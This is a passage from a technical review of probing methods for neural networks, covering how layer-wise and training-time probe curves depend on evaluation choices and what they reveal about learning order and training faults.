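Near-duplicates are especially a problem when each token is a separate example, because neighbouring tokens in a sequence often have similar activations. Jiang therefore divides whole sequences between training and test sets before extracting single positions. Jia and Mu keep all examples from one question in the same set, and report that not doing so would have changed their scores by at most two points. The effect could be larger elsewhere, and it would be greatest at layers whose activations identify the individual sequence. These may not be the layers that encode the label.

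A test set from a different source can have a much larger effect. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that contain the same alarming words. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUCs were between 0.878 and 0.931 on held-out kinds of prompt from the same collection. On prompts from another benchmark, they fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the order of the three lower-scoring models reversed. The order of layers could change in the same way.

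Picking the best layer by its test score also biases the reported score upward. Suppose 16 layers are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about six points on average. Layers scored on the same examples share some of their errors, so the real bias is smaller. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own earlier plots because they had selected its layers this way.

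The "best layer" can also depend on how ties are broken. In Jiang's bracket task, every architecture reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. For one four-layer network, the nominal best layer was layer 2 with two random seeds and layer 3 with two others. Jiang therefore names the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum.

The seed used to train the network affects the curve much more than the seed that sets the probe's initial weights. The probe's loss is convex, so its seed hardly matters if the fit converges. Jiang trained transformers with four different seeds to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. At one middle layer, the probe's score ranged from 0.266 to 0.951 across seeds, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A depth curve from any one of those networks would be an unreliable guide to the architecture.

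That scale is chance-normalised accuracy, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two classes and 0.56 with eleven, so the correction matters when comparing curves for different labels. But the correction assumes that the classes are equally common. When Jiang probed for bracket counts in real Python code, where most nesting is shallow, overall accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) differed by as much as 0.55.

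Errors in the labels can matter more than how the probe is fitted. Jia and Mu first labelled the model's reactions with simple keyword rules, and a probe predicted those labels with 99.9% accuracy. When they replaced the rules with another language model's judgements, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached only 75.0%. The first probe had partly learned which kind of error they had planted, because the keyword rules had leaked that information into the labels.

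### Fixed, refitted and online probes

Comparing checkpoints also raises the question of whether to refit the probe at each one. Suppose two equally common classes have activations that form round Gaussian clouds, with means 2 standard deviations either side of the boundary. The best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time. Now suppose training rotates the line joining the two means by an angle θ and changes nothing else. A probe fitted before the rotation still measures position along the old direction, where the means are now 2 cos θ standard deviations from the boundary. Its accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

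| Rotation | Accuracy of fixed probe | Loss of fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 0.06 |
| 30° | 95.8% | 0.11 |
| 60° | 84.1% | 0.43 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 1.75 |

A refitted probe keeps its accuracy of 97.7% and its loss of 0.06 throughout because the classes stay equally far apart. The fixed probe's decline therefore measures only how outdated its rule has become. Loss and accuracy can also give different impressions. At 90 degrees, the fixed probe is right half the time, but its loss is well above the 0.693 it would get by giving both classes equal probability, because its predictions are still confident.

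An online probe falls between these two. Its loss at training step t is

L_online(t) = L*(t) + lag(t),

where L*(t) is the lowest loss that any linear probe could reach on the current activations and lag(t) is the excess from weights that haven't caught up. Alain and Bengio assume that the probes are optimal at every moment, which amounts to setting the lag to zero. In the example above, an online probe that always trails the features by 30 degrees scores 95.8% although the features never get worse. The lag will tend to be largest when the network changes fastest, which is often the period of most interest.

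A new online probe also has to learn its own task. Its accuracy would rise from chance even if the network's weights never changed, and the curve could look like learning by the network. Running the same online probe on an unchanging copy of the network would show how much of the rise comes from the probe's own learning. Refitting probes at a few checkpoints would give an estimate of the remaining lag. Online probes are still useful for monitoring because they give a reading at every step without storing checkpoints.

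Training can change a network's activations in ways that make a fixed probe perform worse. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's score fell only to 0.792. They note that this difference doesn't separate rotation from loss of information. Rotation alone can't explain both declines, because it wouldn't have lowered the refitted probe's score, but the label's information could still be present and just harder to decode linearly. The refitted probe's decline is also uncertain, because the same preprint elsewhere reports no detectable trend for refitted probes during this kind of training.

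Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, produced a larger gap by damaging a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They switched off the component that compresses each table row's features into one vector, then probed later activations. The original probe's accuracy dropped from 0.812 to 0.555, but a new probe reached 0.752. Most of the class information was therefore still linearly accessible, but in a form the original probe could not use.

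Tsatsos found much less damage after taking each probe from a base language model and applying it unchanged to two later models trained from that base. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The Gaussian example predicts small losses at such angles, but the observed losses were even smaller. For one group of later models, the cosines were 0.82 to 0.86, and the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved. This may be because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe doesn't use. The angle is also an unreliable measure, since its cosine varied between 0.63 and 0.99 across subsets of the data for one model when Tsatsos measured it on unscaled activations.

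In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a given problem. Their main probe is a small transformer that takes in activations from all layers. When fitted to OLMo3-7B at step 200,000, it had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the final checkpoint. Another nonlinear probe, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568. The linear baseline averaged only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was fitted to. They give no transfer results for it, so it's unclear from this study whether linear probes transfer.

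They attribute the transfer to a stable relation between activations and success. A simpler explanation may be that the probe mostly detects hard problems, which tend to stay hard from one checkpoint to the next. This would fit one of their own tests, in which they damaged a checkpoint with random noise. Its average success rate fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The AUC stayed high because it depends only on the ranking of the problems.

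The choice of metric had a similar effect in a second model, Apertus-8B. At the final checkpoint, an early probe had an AUC of 0.743, about 5% lower than the 0.786 of a refitted probe. Its mean squared error was 0.138 against 0.109, which is 26% higher. The early probe would therefore be much less satisfactory for estimating how often the model succeeds than for ranking problems.

### What a paper should report

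For a curve to be comparable across layers and checkpoints, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- the activations at each layer: their number, the method for reducing it, the token positions, and whether normalisation comes before or after the measurement;
- the scaling, the penalty and the optimiser, with the penalty selected at each layer and evidence that every fit converged;
- whether the probes are fixed, refitted or online, and for online probes the number of updates per network step;
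- the number of examples per class, the unit of the data split (tokens, sequences or questions), and the data that determined the penalty and any "best" layer;
- held-out loss as well as accuracy at every layer, beside the accuracy of guessing and the untrained baseline;
- the spread over test examples, random subsets of activations and, for claims about an architecture, separately trained networks.

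Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, as the factor of 64 shows. The most useful addition is therefore a second curve, fitted with a different penalty and scaling. Refitting on stored activations takes little compute, and any bend that disappears in the second curve probably came from how the probe was fitted.

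## What do curves over training show about when something is learned?

Researchers often reduce a training-time curve to its onset step, the first checkpoint where the curve is above a chosen threshold, to say whether a model learned one thing before another. But the onset step also depends on the threshold, the spacing of the checkpoints and the dataset, which is partly why published studies disagree about the order of learning.

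### Choosing a threshold

Reblitz-Richardson uses a fixed threshold of 70% mean accuracy to mark onset in OLMo-2 1B. One of the preprint's curves levels off at about 77%, so an 80% threshold would have implied that the model never learned that label. A threshold also gives unstable results if it is close to the curve's value at some checkpoint. For the dataset of morally loaded words, the preprint reports mean accuracy at step 1,000 as 76.0% in one set of results and 73.1% in another. A 75% threshold would put onset at step 1,000 in the first set and at a later checkpoint in the second.

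A relative threshold adapts to each curve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, recorded how many training steps a model needed to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its best score on a task. Every task then has an onset, even one that the model barely learns. Suppose accuracy is 60% before training and never rises above 65%. Since 90% of the best score is 58.5%, the onset is step 0. It is safer to measure progress from the untrained baseline:

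(a_t − a₀) / (a_max − a₀),

where a_t is the accuracy at step t, a₀ the accuracy before training and a_max the best accuracy. In this example, the curve completes 90% of its rise at 64.5%. With a total rise of only five points, though, sampling error on a few hundred test examples could still shift the onset a long way.

A single onset step also can't describe a curve unless the score stays up once it has risen, and some of the scores in *Probing Across Time* don't. One task asks a model to choose between words like "always" and "never" to complete a statement about, for example, whether chickens have horns. The model's score on this task was highest before training. On a task about antonyms and negation, the score rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training and rose again towards the end.

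### Checkpoint spacing

Widely spaced checkpoints can hide the order of learning. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained from different random starting weights for 2 million steps. The earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already contained close to the final amount of information for many tasks, so those tasks would all have shared an onset of 20,000. They therefore repeated the early training from five of the starting points, saved 29 more checkpoints, and found that most of the improvement happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

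Step counts are also hard to compare between models, because the amount of text per step varies. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put 10,000 steps of their BERT training at 133 million tokens. OLMo-2 1B processes about 76 billion tokens in 36,000 steps, or roughly 2.1 million per step. By step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start in Reblitz-Richardson's series, it has processed about 16 times as much text as BERT had by step 10,000. If OLMo-2 learns something after as few tokens as BERT took to learn parts of speech, its onset in that series will be step 1,000, regardless of when in those first 1,000 steps the model learned it.

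Percentages of training have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, reached 97% of its improvement on linguistic probes within 20% of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report that BERT acquired syntax rapidly after 0.5% of training. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the BERT run was twice as long in steps and the last few per cent of a score can take much longer than the rest.

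### Grammar before facts

Liu and colleagues repeated RoBERTa's training for 1 million steps on 205 GB of text and tested about 62 checkpoints. Scores on linguistic tests rose first. Scores on most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best value, and the model hardly learned many of the reasoning tasks.

Only one of their five test suites used linear probes, training a linear classifier on a weighted sum of all the layers to predict annotations such as part of speech. The other suites tested the model's own predictions for hidden words, such as a birthplace. A fact could be linearly accessible long before the model produces it as an answer, so comparing probes for grammar with predictions for facts doesn't establish whether grammar or facts became linearly accessible first. But the ordering doesn't depend entirely on this difference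 in method, because a grammar suite that also used the model's own predictions reached 97% at 36% of training, earlier than most of the tests of facts.

The training text affected how fast models learned and their final scores more than the order in which they learned things. Liu and colleagues trained further models, each on about 12 GB of Wikipedia, news or stories. All three learned linguistic knowledge first, while factual scores varied most between them. Three of the factual tests came from Wikipedia, which may be why the Wikipedia model learned them faster than the news model. Reducing the Wikipedia text from 12 GB to 4 GB made little difference, but training on 36 GB of mixed text gave better results throughout.

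*Subspace Chronicles* tracks nine tasks in finer detail, all with linear probes. Part of speech and topic reached 90% of their final score within about 10,000 steps. Syntactic dependencies (such as which word is the subject of which verb) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) took until about step 100,000. Scores for recognizing names were still improving after that. The results varied little across the five starting points, so this is the best-replicated timeline among the studies here.

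Even these curves average over things the model learns at different times. Among parts of speech, nouns kept improving after the other classes had levelled off. Within the category of names, those of people and organisations improved late, while times and numbers settled early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the late classes are open-ended, since new people and companies keep appearing during training, while the number of determiners is limited. The onset for names as a whole therefore depends on how many of each kind the dataset contains.

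Studies of larger language models agree that probe accuracy rises early, but they are less informative about order. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear probe to each of 32 layers at 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. They repeated this for five datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and robustness. Accuracy rose early, then fluctuated for the rest of training, and was highest in the middle layers.

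The names of these labels are broader than what the probes detect. For robustness, Qian and colleagues changed the case of 5% of the letters in film-review sentences and trained the probe to tell changed sentences from originals. High accuracy shows that the case changes affect the activations consistently. A model could produce the same result even if these changes easily confused it, so the curve doesn't show when the model became robust.

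### Do early layers settle first?

Training-time curves for separate layers raise the question of whether a network's lower layers learn first. The best-known evidence comes from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which compared each layer during training with the layers of the finished network, without using labels. The method first keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance in each set of activations. It then finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each set, that correlate as strongly as possible over the same inputs. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

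In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the layers nearest the input approached their final state first, though the very top layers didn't fit this pattern. Raghu and colleagues used this to save computation by freezing layers one by one during training, starting with those nearest the input. The networks trained this way also did better on new images.

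Part of the bottom-up order follows from how a network computes. Layer 5's activations depend on the weights of layers 1 to 5, so they will usually keep changing while layer 1's weights are changing, even if layer 5's own weights have stopped. Layer 1's activations depend only on its own weights, so they can stabilize before the rest of the network does.

Lower layers don't always settle first, though. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) studied a two-layer recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time, and found that the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite in a five-layer recurrent model. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger training set explains the difference.

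A layer can also have high probe accuracy when its similarity to its final state is low, or the reverse, because similarity covers everything in the layer, and most of that has nothing to do with any particular label. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and one of them carries the label. If that direction has settled while the other 99 still bear no relation to their final state, similarity is about 0.01, but a linear probe already reaches its final accuracy. If the other 99 have settled and the label's direction is still missing, similarity is about 0.99 and the probe does no better than guessing.

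Saphra and Lopez found this kind of disagreement in practice. Classifiers trained on their model's activations gave nearly flat curves over training, while the activations kept changing and the model kept improving at predicting words. They concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns.

That conclusion is too broad for linear probes. Saphra and Lopez's classifier had a ReLU layer, so it could learn nonlinear rules. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers scored almost as well on an untrained RoBERTa as on a trained one for some tasks, and a flexible classifier could have flattened Saphra and Lopez's curves in the same way. Saphra and Lopez also didn't measure their recurrent model during training until it had made a full pass through 227 million tokens. BERT had made most of its progress on parts of speech by 133 million, so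 the recurrent model may have done most of its learning before that measurement.

The probes in *Subspace Chronicles* give some support to a bottom-up order, but for a different quantity, the weight each probe learns to give each layer. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the weights for all nine tasks moved into the lower half of BERT, which suggests that useful combinations of words first appeared there. The weights then moved upwards until about step 10,000. The tasks separated only later, with topic moving down and sentiment moving up, so the familiar arrangement of simple properties in lower layers and complex ones in higher layers developed late in this model.

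### Four onsets in OLMo-2

Reblitz-Richardson applies the same probe to four datasets at all 37 checkpoints, the last at step 36,000. One dataset contains the pairs with morally loaded words, another contains pairs that differ in a positive or negative adjective, and a third contains pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. In the fourth, the harder, compositional dataset, the words that differ are individually mild, as in giving a last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.

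| Dataset | Word-count accuracy | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral pairs | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammaticality | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the words in each sentence and ignores their order. The better it does on a dataset, the earlier the probe's onset. With four datasets, the two orderings had a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly by accident, so the match is only suggestive. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the onset at step 1,000 shows when moral vocabulary becomes easy to separate from neutral vocabulary, and gives little evidence of when the model represents moral meaning.

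The way the probe receives a sentence makes this more likely. Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations over the sentence's n tokens, so the probe's score is

w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n + b.

Each token adds its own score to the total. If a layer's activation at each token mostly reflects the word there, the probe is close to a classifier that uses counts of each word. Such a probe relies on the network only to give related words similar activations.

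Averaging also removes word order unless the network has already encoded it in the individual tokens' activations. This may be why grammaticality comes last here, although grammar came first for Liu and colleagues. Some of Reblitz-Richardson's ungrammatical sentences contain the same words as their grammatical partners in a different order. The probes for RoBERTa and BERT instead predicted an annotation for each word, which is often possible from the word alone. Syntax therefore appeared early or late in training depending on the task used to test it.

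The order of the last two onsets is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional probe with four random splits of the data, and the onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The average curve crosses the threshold at step 5,000, with an accuracy of 0.709 ± 0.025. Grammaticality had only one split, and its onset at step 6,000 is within this range. The compositional test set has just 40 pairs, or 80 sentences, so an accuracy of 70% at one layer has a standard error of about five percentage points. All the checkpoints come from a single training run, so the spread doesn't include variation from retraining the model with different starting weights.

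### What the held-out constructions add

The compositional dataset has 50 sentence pairs of each of four types, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the role of a person involved. To check that the probe wasn't memorising particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. In the finished model, accuracy averaged 0.848, almost the same as the 0.858 on new pairs of familiar types. A word-count classifier scored only 0.598 on the same test.

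Accuracy on the held-out type rose from 0.55 at the start of training to 0.667 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and a plateau of about 0.82. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000, two checkpoints before the ordinary compositional onset, which is odd because the held-out test should be harder. The ordinary onset probably came later because it uses an average over all 16 layers, including those where the label is hard to read, while the held-out results come from better layers. If so, averaging delayed the onset by about 2,000 steps.

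The result rules out a probe that relies only on a list of words from its training pairs, but it doesn't fully rule out word meaning as an explanation. A word-count classifier has no information about a new word, whereas a language model gives "innocent" and "safe" related activations. A probe could learn that pleasant words go with the moral sentence and apply this to new pleasant words without using context. That would work for "innocent" against "guilty" and "safe" against "hurt", but not for "hungry" against "wealthy". Accuracy was at least 0.80 on each of the four types, so context probably does contribute. A probe on fixed word vectors would be a better baseline than word counts. Liu and colleagues included one, using GloVe, a standard set of such vectors.

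### Measuring change after accuracy levels off

The curve for moral words is nearly flat over about the last 90% of the series, with mean accuracy rising from 0.942 at step 4,000 to 0.953 at step 36,000. Accuracy can stay flat while the classes are still moving apart, as in the earlier example with one unit.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore measures how much random noise the classification can withstand. Let m be a sentence's distance from the boundary, counted as positive if the probe classifies the sentence correctly:

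m = y(w·h + b)/‖w‖,

where y is +1 or −1 depending on the label. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every activation. Only movement at right angles to the boundary can change the classification, and this part of the noise is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The sentence stays on the correct side if m + σz > 0, where z is a standard normal variable. The probability of this is Φ(m/σ).

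If every sentence is at distance m from the boundary, the probe's accuracy is also Φ(m/σ). It falls to 0.6 when m/σ = 0.253, which gives σ ≈ 4m. In real data the distances vary, but when σ is large compared with them, Φ(m/σ) is close to ½ + 0.4m/σ. Averaging this over the sentences replaces m with the average distance, counting misclassified sentences as negative. The critical noise, the level at which accuracy falls below 0.6, is therefore about four times that average.

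Redundancy also raises critical noise. Suppose k activations each equal +a for one class and −a for the other. A probe that weights them equally puts each class at a distance of a√k from the decision boundary, so it tolerates twice as much noise with four copies of a signal as with one. High critical noise could therefore mean a single strong signal or many weak ones.

These are the preprint's results for moral words, averaged over all the layers and over groups of early and late layers:

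| Step | Accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy hardly changes after step 4,000, while critical noise falls by about three quarters. Late layers also appear far more robust than early ones. The critical noise values are coarse, however, because Reblitz-Richardson tested only seven noise levels between 0.1 and 100, each about three times the one before. Two layers whose accuracy first falls below 0.6 at σ = 3.1 and σ = 9.9 would both be recorded as 10.

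### The effect of activation scale

Critical noise has the same units as the activations, so doubling every activation doubles the critical noise, although the classes are no easier to tell apart. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation grows from 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late layers. This growth alone would make late layers look about eight times more robust.

Reblitz-Richardson checked this by rescaling every layer's activations at every checkpoint to the same typical size and refitting the probes. Without rescaling, critical noise in late layers was 7 to 15 times that in early layers for much of training. With rescaling, the ratio stayed near 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the ordering from early to late layers did not hold. Even the remaining factor of 2 may not reflect robustness, because rescaling equalizes only the overall size of the activations. Some layers may spread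 their activations over many directions and others over few, which also changes the effect of noise.

Rescaling also removed the decline over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 without rescaling, but rose from 13.8 to 15.0 with it. Most of the change that accuracy had missed was therefore a change in the size of the activations. For this model's training curve, the corrected numbers don't support the claim in the preprint's title that noise resolves what accuracy can't. To his credit, Reblitz-Richardson reports the correction in full.

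Comparisons of one layer across checkpoints also seem to need rescaling, although Reblitz-Richardson recommends the uncorrected measure for them on the grounds that scale is fixed within a layer. In the uncorrected results, the measure falls over training in early, middle and late layers, but on average this fall disappears after rescaling, most likely because activations at a given layer shrank during training.

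The best remaining evidence for the noise measure is a fine-tuning experiment. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and one on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy ended between 0.74 and 0.75 in all three. The copy trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, even after rescaling. But rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between this copy and the fables copy runs from 0.01 to 0.91. The evidence is weak because there was only one training run per text, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

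### Other evidence of change behind a flat curve

Studies with other measures do find continued change after scores level off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe and transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. For part of speech, codelength kept falling after the probe's score levelled off at about step 10,000, so the label was still becoming easier to extract. The probes' directions were also still turning by 5 to 20 degrees between successive checkpoints at the end of training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the word vectors at a model's input, which kept moving substantially after their correlations with linguistic features peaked at about 15% of training.

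*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives a more extreme case from reinforcement learning. A refitted probe separated reasoning questions from factual ones with an AUC of 1.00 both before and after the training, but its direction turned by about 63 degrees. With 400 examples and 1,024 activations, many different directions can separate the classes perfectly, so the probe's direction could change arbitrarily. But only one line connects the two class averages, and it turned by about the same amount. The perfect AUC is less impressive because a classifier using only the words of the questions reached 96% accuracy.

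A direction found partway through training can also remain useful in the finished model. Qian and colleagues took the difference between average activations for true and false statements halfway through their model's training, then added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, slightly more than the 70% they got with a direction from the chat model.

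Some curves fall instead of levelling off. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes on OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B to identify a word's lemma, its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than in the finished models. Over the same period, the probes' advantage over a control task with random labels increased, so accuracy on the control task must have fallen even faster. The paper suggests that the models' representations become less tied to the surface identity of words later in training. Reporting only the onset step would show that the lemma was readable early but leave out the later decline.

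In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) tracked the shape of the depth curve instead of its height. Rahbar fitted an S-shaped function to each curve and found that the average steepness in Pythia-410M jumped from 39.6 to 66.0 at step 256. By the preprint's formula, most of the rise takes 4.39/β layers, where β is the steepness. That is 0.11 layers before the jump and 0.07 after it. One measurement per layer can't distinguish these widths, so if β really is in units of layers, the jump probably reflects how the fitting handles very steep curves. Pythia's early checkpoints also come at doubling intervals, leaving a wide gap on either side of step 256.

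These curves show when a label becomes readable, which may differ from when the model starts to use it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tried to measure directly when features are used. They trained a model that finds matching features in three checkpoints at once, then estimated how much each feature contributed to performance on grammatical tasks at each checkpoint. Some features appeared during training, some persisted and others disappeared.

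## Which training faults can probe curves expose?

A network can reach a low training loss while many of its layers do nothing useful, or while its readout makes poor use of good features. The loss can't reveal either fault because it depends only on the final predictions. Probes measure the intermediate layers, so they can help locate the problem. Most of the evidence comes from networks that researchers deliberately trained badly, which makes the faults easy to confirm but doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary training.

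### A bypassed half of a network

Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, each with 128 units, to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. They deliberately made it far too deep for the task, so that it would normally fail to train. They then added a skip connection that carries the signal past the first half of the layers to the second half. With this connection, ordinary gradient descent worked. They expected the second half to become useful first, but didn't know whether the first half would follow.

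The paper's figure shows the network with its skip connection and the probes' results after 2,000 training steps. The weights in the bypassed half weren't zero, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through it. In effect, the skip connection had made a 64-layer network trainable, and the other 64 layers contributed nothing. A researcher looking only at the training loss would have concluded that it had made a 128-layer network trainable.

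Shrinking activations are one plausible cause. If each layer multiplies the typical size of its activations by 0.7, then after 64 layers the differences between images are about 10⁻¹⁰ of their original size, and the second half receives almost nothing except the signal from the skip connection. Gradients can shrink in the same way as they pass back through the segment, so training would hardly change its weights and would be unlikely to fix the problem.

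Activations this small could also keep a probe near chance even if the digits were still linearly separable, if the probe had a weight penalty or too few training steps. Standardising the activations and refitting the probe would show whether that had happened. The distinction matters little for the network itself, since its next layer receives the same tiny numbers. The short run is a bigger limitation, because the first half of the network might have become useful after step 2,000.

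### Would random layers do as well?

A more direct test for unused layers is to freeze them at their random starting weights, train the rest of the network and compare the results. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, applied this test to two alternatives to backpropagation, the ordinary training method, which carries the error backwards through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment passes the error through fixed random matrices instead, and direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each layer through a separate random matrix. Researchers study both as possible models of learning in brains and for use in specialised hardware.

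The main test network is a stack of residual blocks, which add to their input as ResNet-50's do. In the baseline, Hao and colleagues trained only the parts before and after the blocks. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes:

| | Two blocks, CIFAR-10 | Four blocks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks, never trained | 34.9% | 17.8% |
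| Backpropagation | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 13.3% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 8.8% |

Training the blocks with feedback alignment gained nothing over the baseline, even though the network's 34.5% accuracy on ten classes is far above guessing. Training did much more damage in a small vision transformer, where random blocks reached 57.0% and the two alternative methods reached only 16.3% and 25.6%.

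Training has harmed blocks that do worse than random ones, rather than just leaving them unused. With both alternative methods, each block can lower its own training loss by producing larger outputs in the right direction, and nothing limits their size. In one four-block network trained by direct feedback alignment, the size of the final activations grew from about 10² to about 10⁸ over 100 passes through the data. A penalty on large outputs controlled the growth and raised accuracy to 36.0%, only about one percentage point better than random blocks.

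The test works only if backpropagation clearly beats the random blocks on the same task, as it does in both columns of the table. If it doesn't, the task probably doesn't need trained depth, and a tie between another method and the baseline isn't evidence about that method. To apply the test to Alain and Bengio's network, one would freeze only the first 64 layers. The same comparison can help interpret flat stretches in networks that train well, where a flat stretch needn't indicate a fault.

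### Two faults in graph networks

Probe scores sometimes get worse with depth, and the remedy depends on the cause. Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, using graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each layer mixes a node's activations with those of its neighbours. Mixing helps when neighbours usually share a label, but too many rounds can make all nodes look alike, a fault called oversmoothing. If neighbours usually have different labels, even one round can do harm. Using fewer layers may cure oversmoothing, while harm from mixing differently labelled neighbours may require a different way of combining them.

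Bao and colleagues fitted a probe to every layer of each trained network and recorded both its accuracy and its uncertainty. For a node to which the probe gives probabilities p₁ to p_C over C classes, the uncertainty is the normalised entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C) / log C.

The normalized entropy of the probe's prediction is 1 if the probe gives every class the same probability and 0 if it is certain. With ten classes, it is about 0.24 if the probe gives one class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the others.

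They then generated artificial graphs with 500 nodes and ten classes, and trained networks of several depths on them. When only 11% of links joined nodes with the same label, entropy rose and accuracy fell from the first layer onwards in both four-layer and ten-layer networks. When 86.5% of links did, the four-layer network improved with depth, but entropy in the ten-layer network rose at the first layer and stayed high through most of the middle layers. Distinguishing the two faults therefore requires a depth curve from a shallow network as well as one from a ten-layer network.

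The experiment is evidence that extra depth caused the second fault, but "oversmoothing" may be the wrong name for it. The first layer of the ten-layer network mixes each node with its neighbours only once, as in the four-layer network, so repeated mixing can't directly explain why entropy is already high at that layer. Perhaps the later layers had smoothed away so much that the first layer no longer received a useful gradient and so trained poorly. A shallower network would be a sensible remedy either way.

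Entropy is convenient because it can be calculated for unlabelled nodes once the probe is fitted. Across 24 combinations of dataset and architecture, the change in entropy from input to final layer had a correlation of −0.67 with the change in probe accuracy, compared with only −0.07 for Dirichlet energy, a standard measure of how much activations differ between neighbours. But a probe can have low entropy and still be wrong. For single nodes in four-layer networks of one type, the average correlation across layers between entropy and the probe's loss on the true class was 0.63 on graphs where neighbours tend to share a label and 0.13 on graphs where they don't. Entropy is therefore least reliable on the graphs where mixing neighbours' activations is most likely to fail, so accuracy is safer wherever labels are available.

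### The gap between a refitted probe and the readout

All the layers before the readout can work properly while the readout itself is at fault. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separate these parts by writing the network as

f(x) = Wφ(x),

where φ(x) is the last set of features and W is the readout. A linear probe on φ(x) has exactly the same form as W. If a refitted probe does much better than W on new inputs, the features contain a better linear rule than the one the network uses.

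Chou and colleagues look for four warning signs over training:

- **Readout overfitting:** the network loses much more accuracy than the probe between training and test data.
- **Degrading features:** the probe's accuracy falls while critical dimension, a measure explained below, rises.
- **A readout worse than the features allow:** the probe is much more accurate than the network.
- **Alignment with a spurious signal:** the features match a misleading set of labels better than the true ones.

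Suppose a network has 100% accuracy on training data and 40% on test data, while a probe on its last features has 75% and 60%. The gap between training and test accuracy is 60 points for the network and 15 for the probe, which suggests that the readout is overfitting. The probe's test accuracy is also 20 points higher than the network's, which shows directly that the readout is worse than the features allow. The gaps alone would be weaker evidence, since a probe that barely learns anything also has a small gap.

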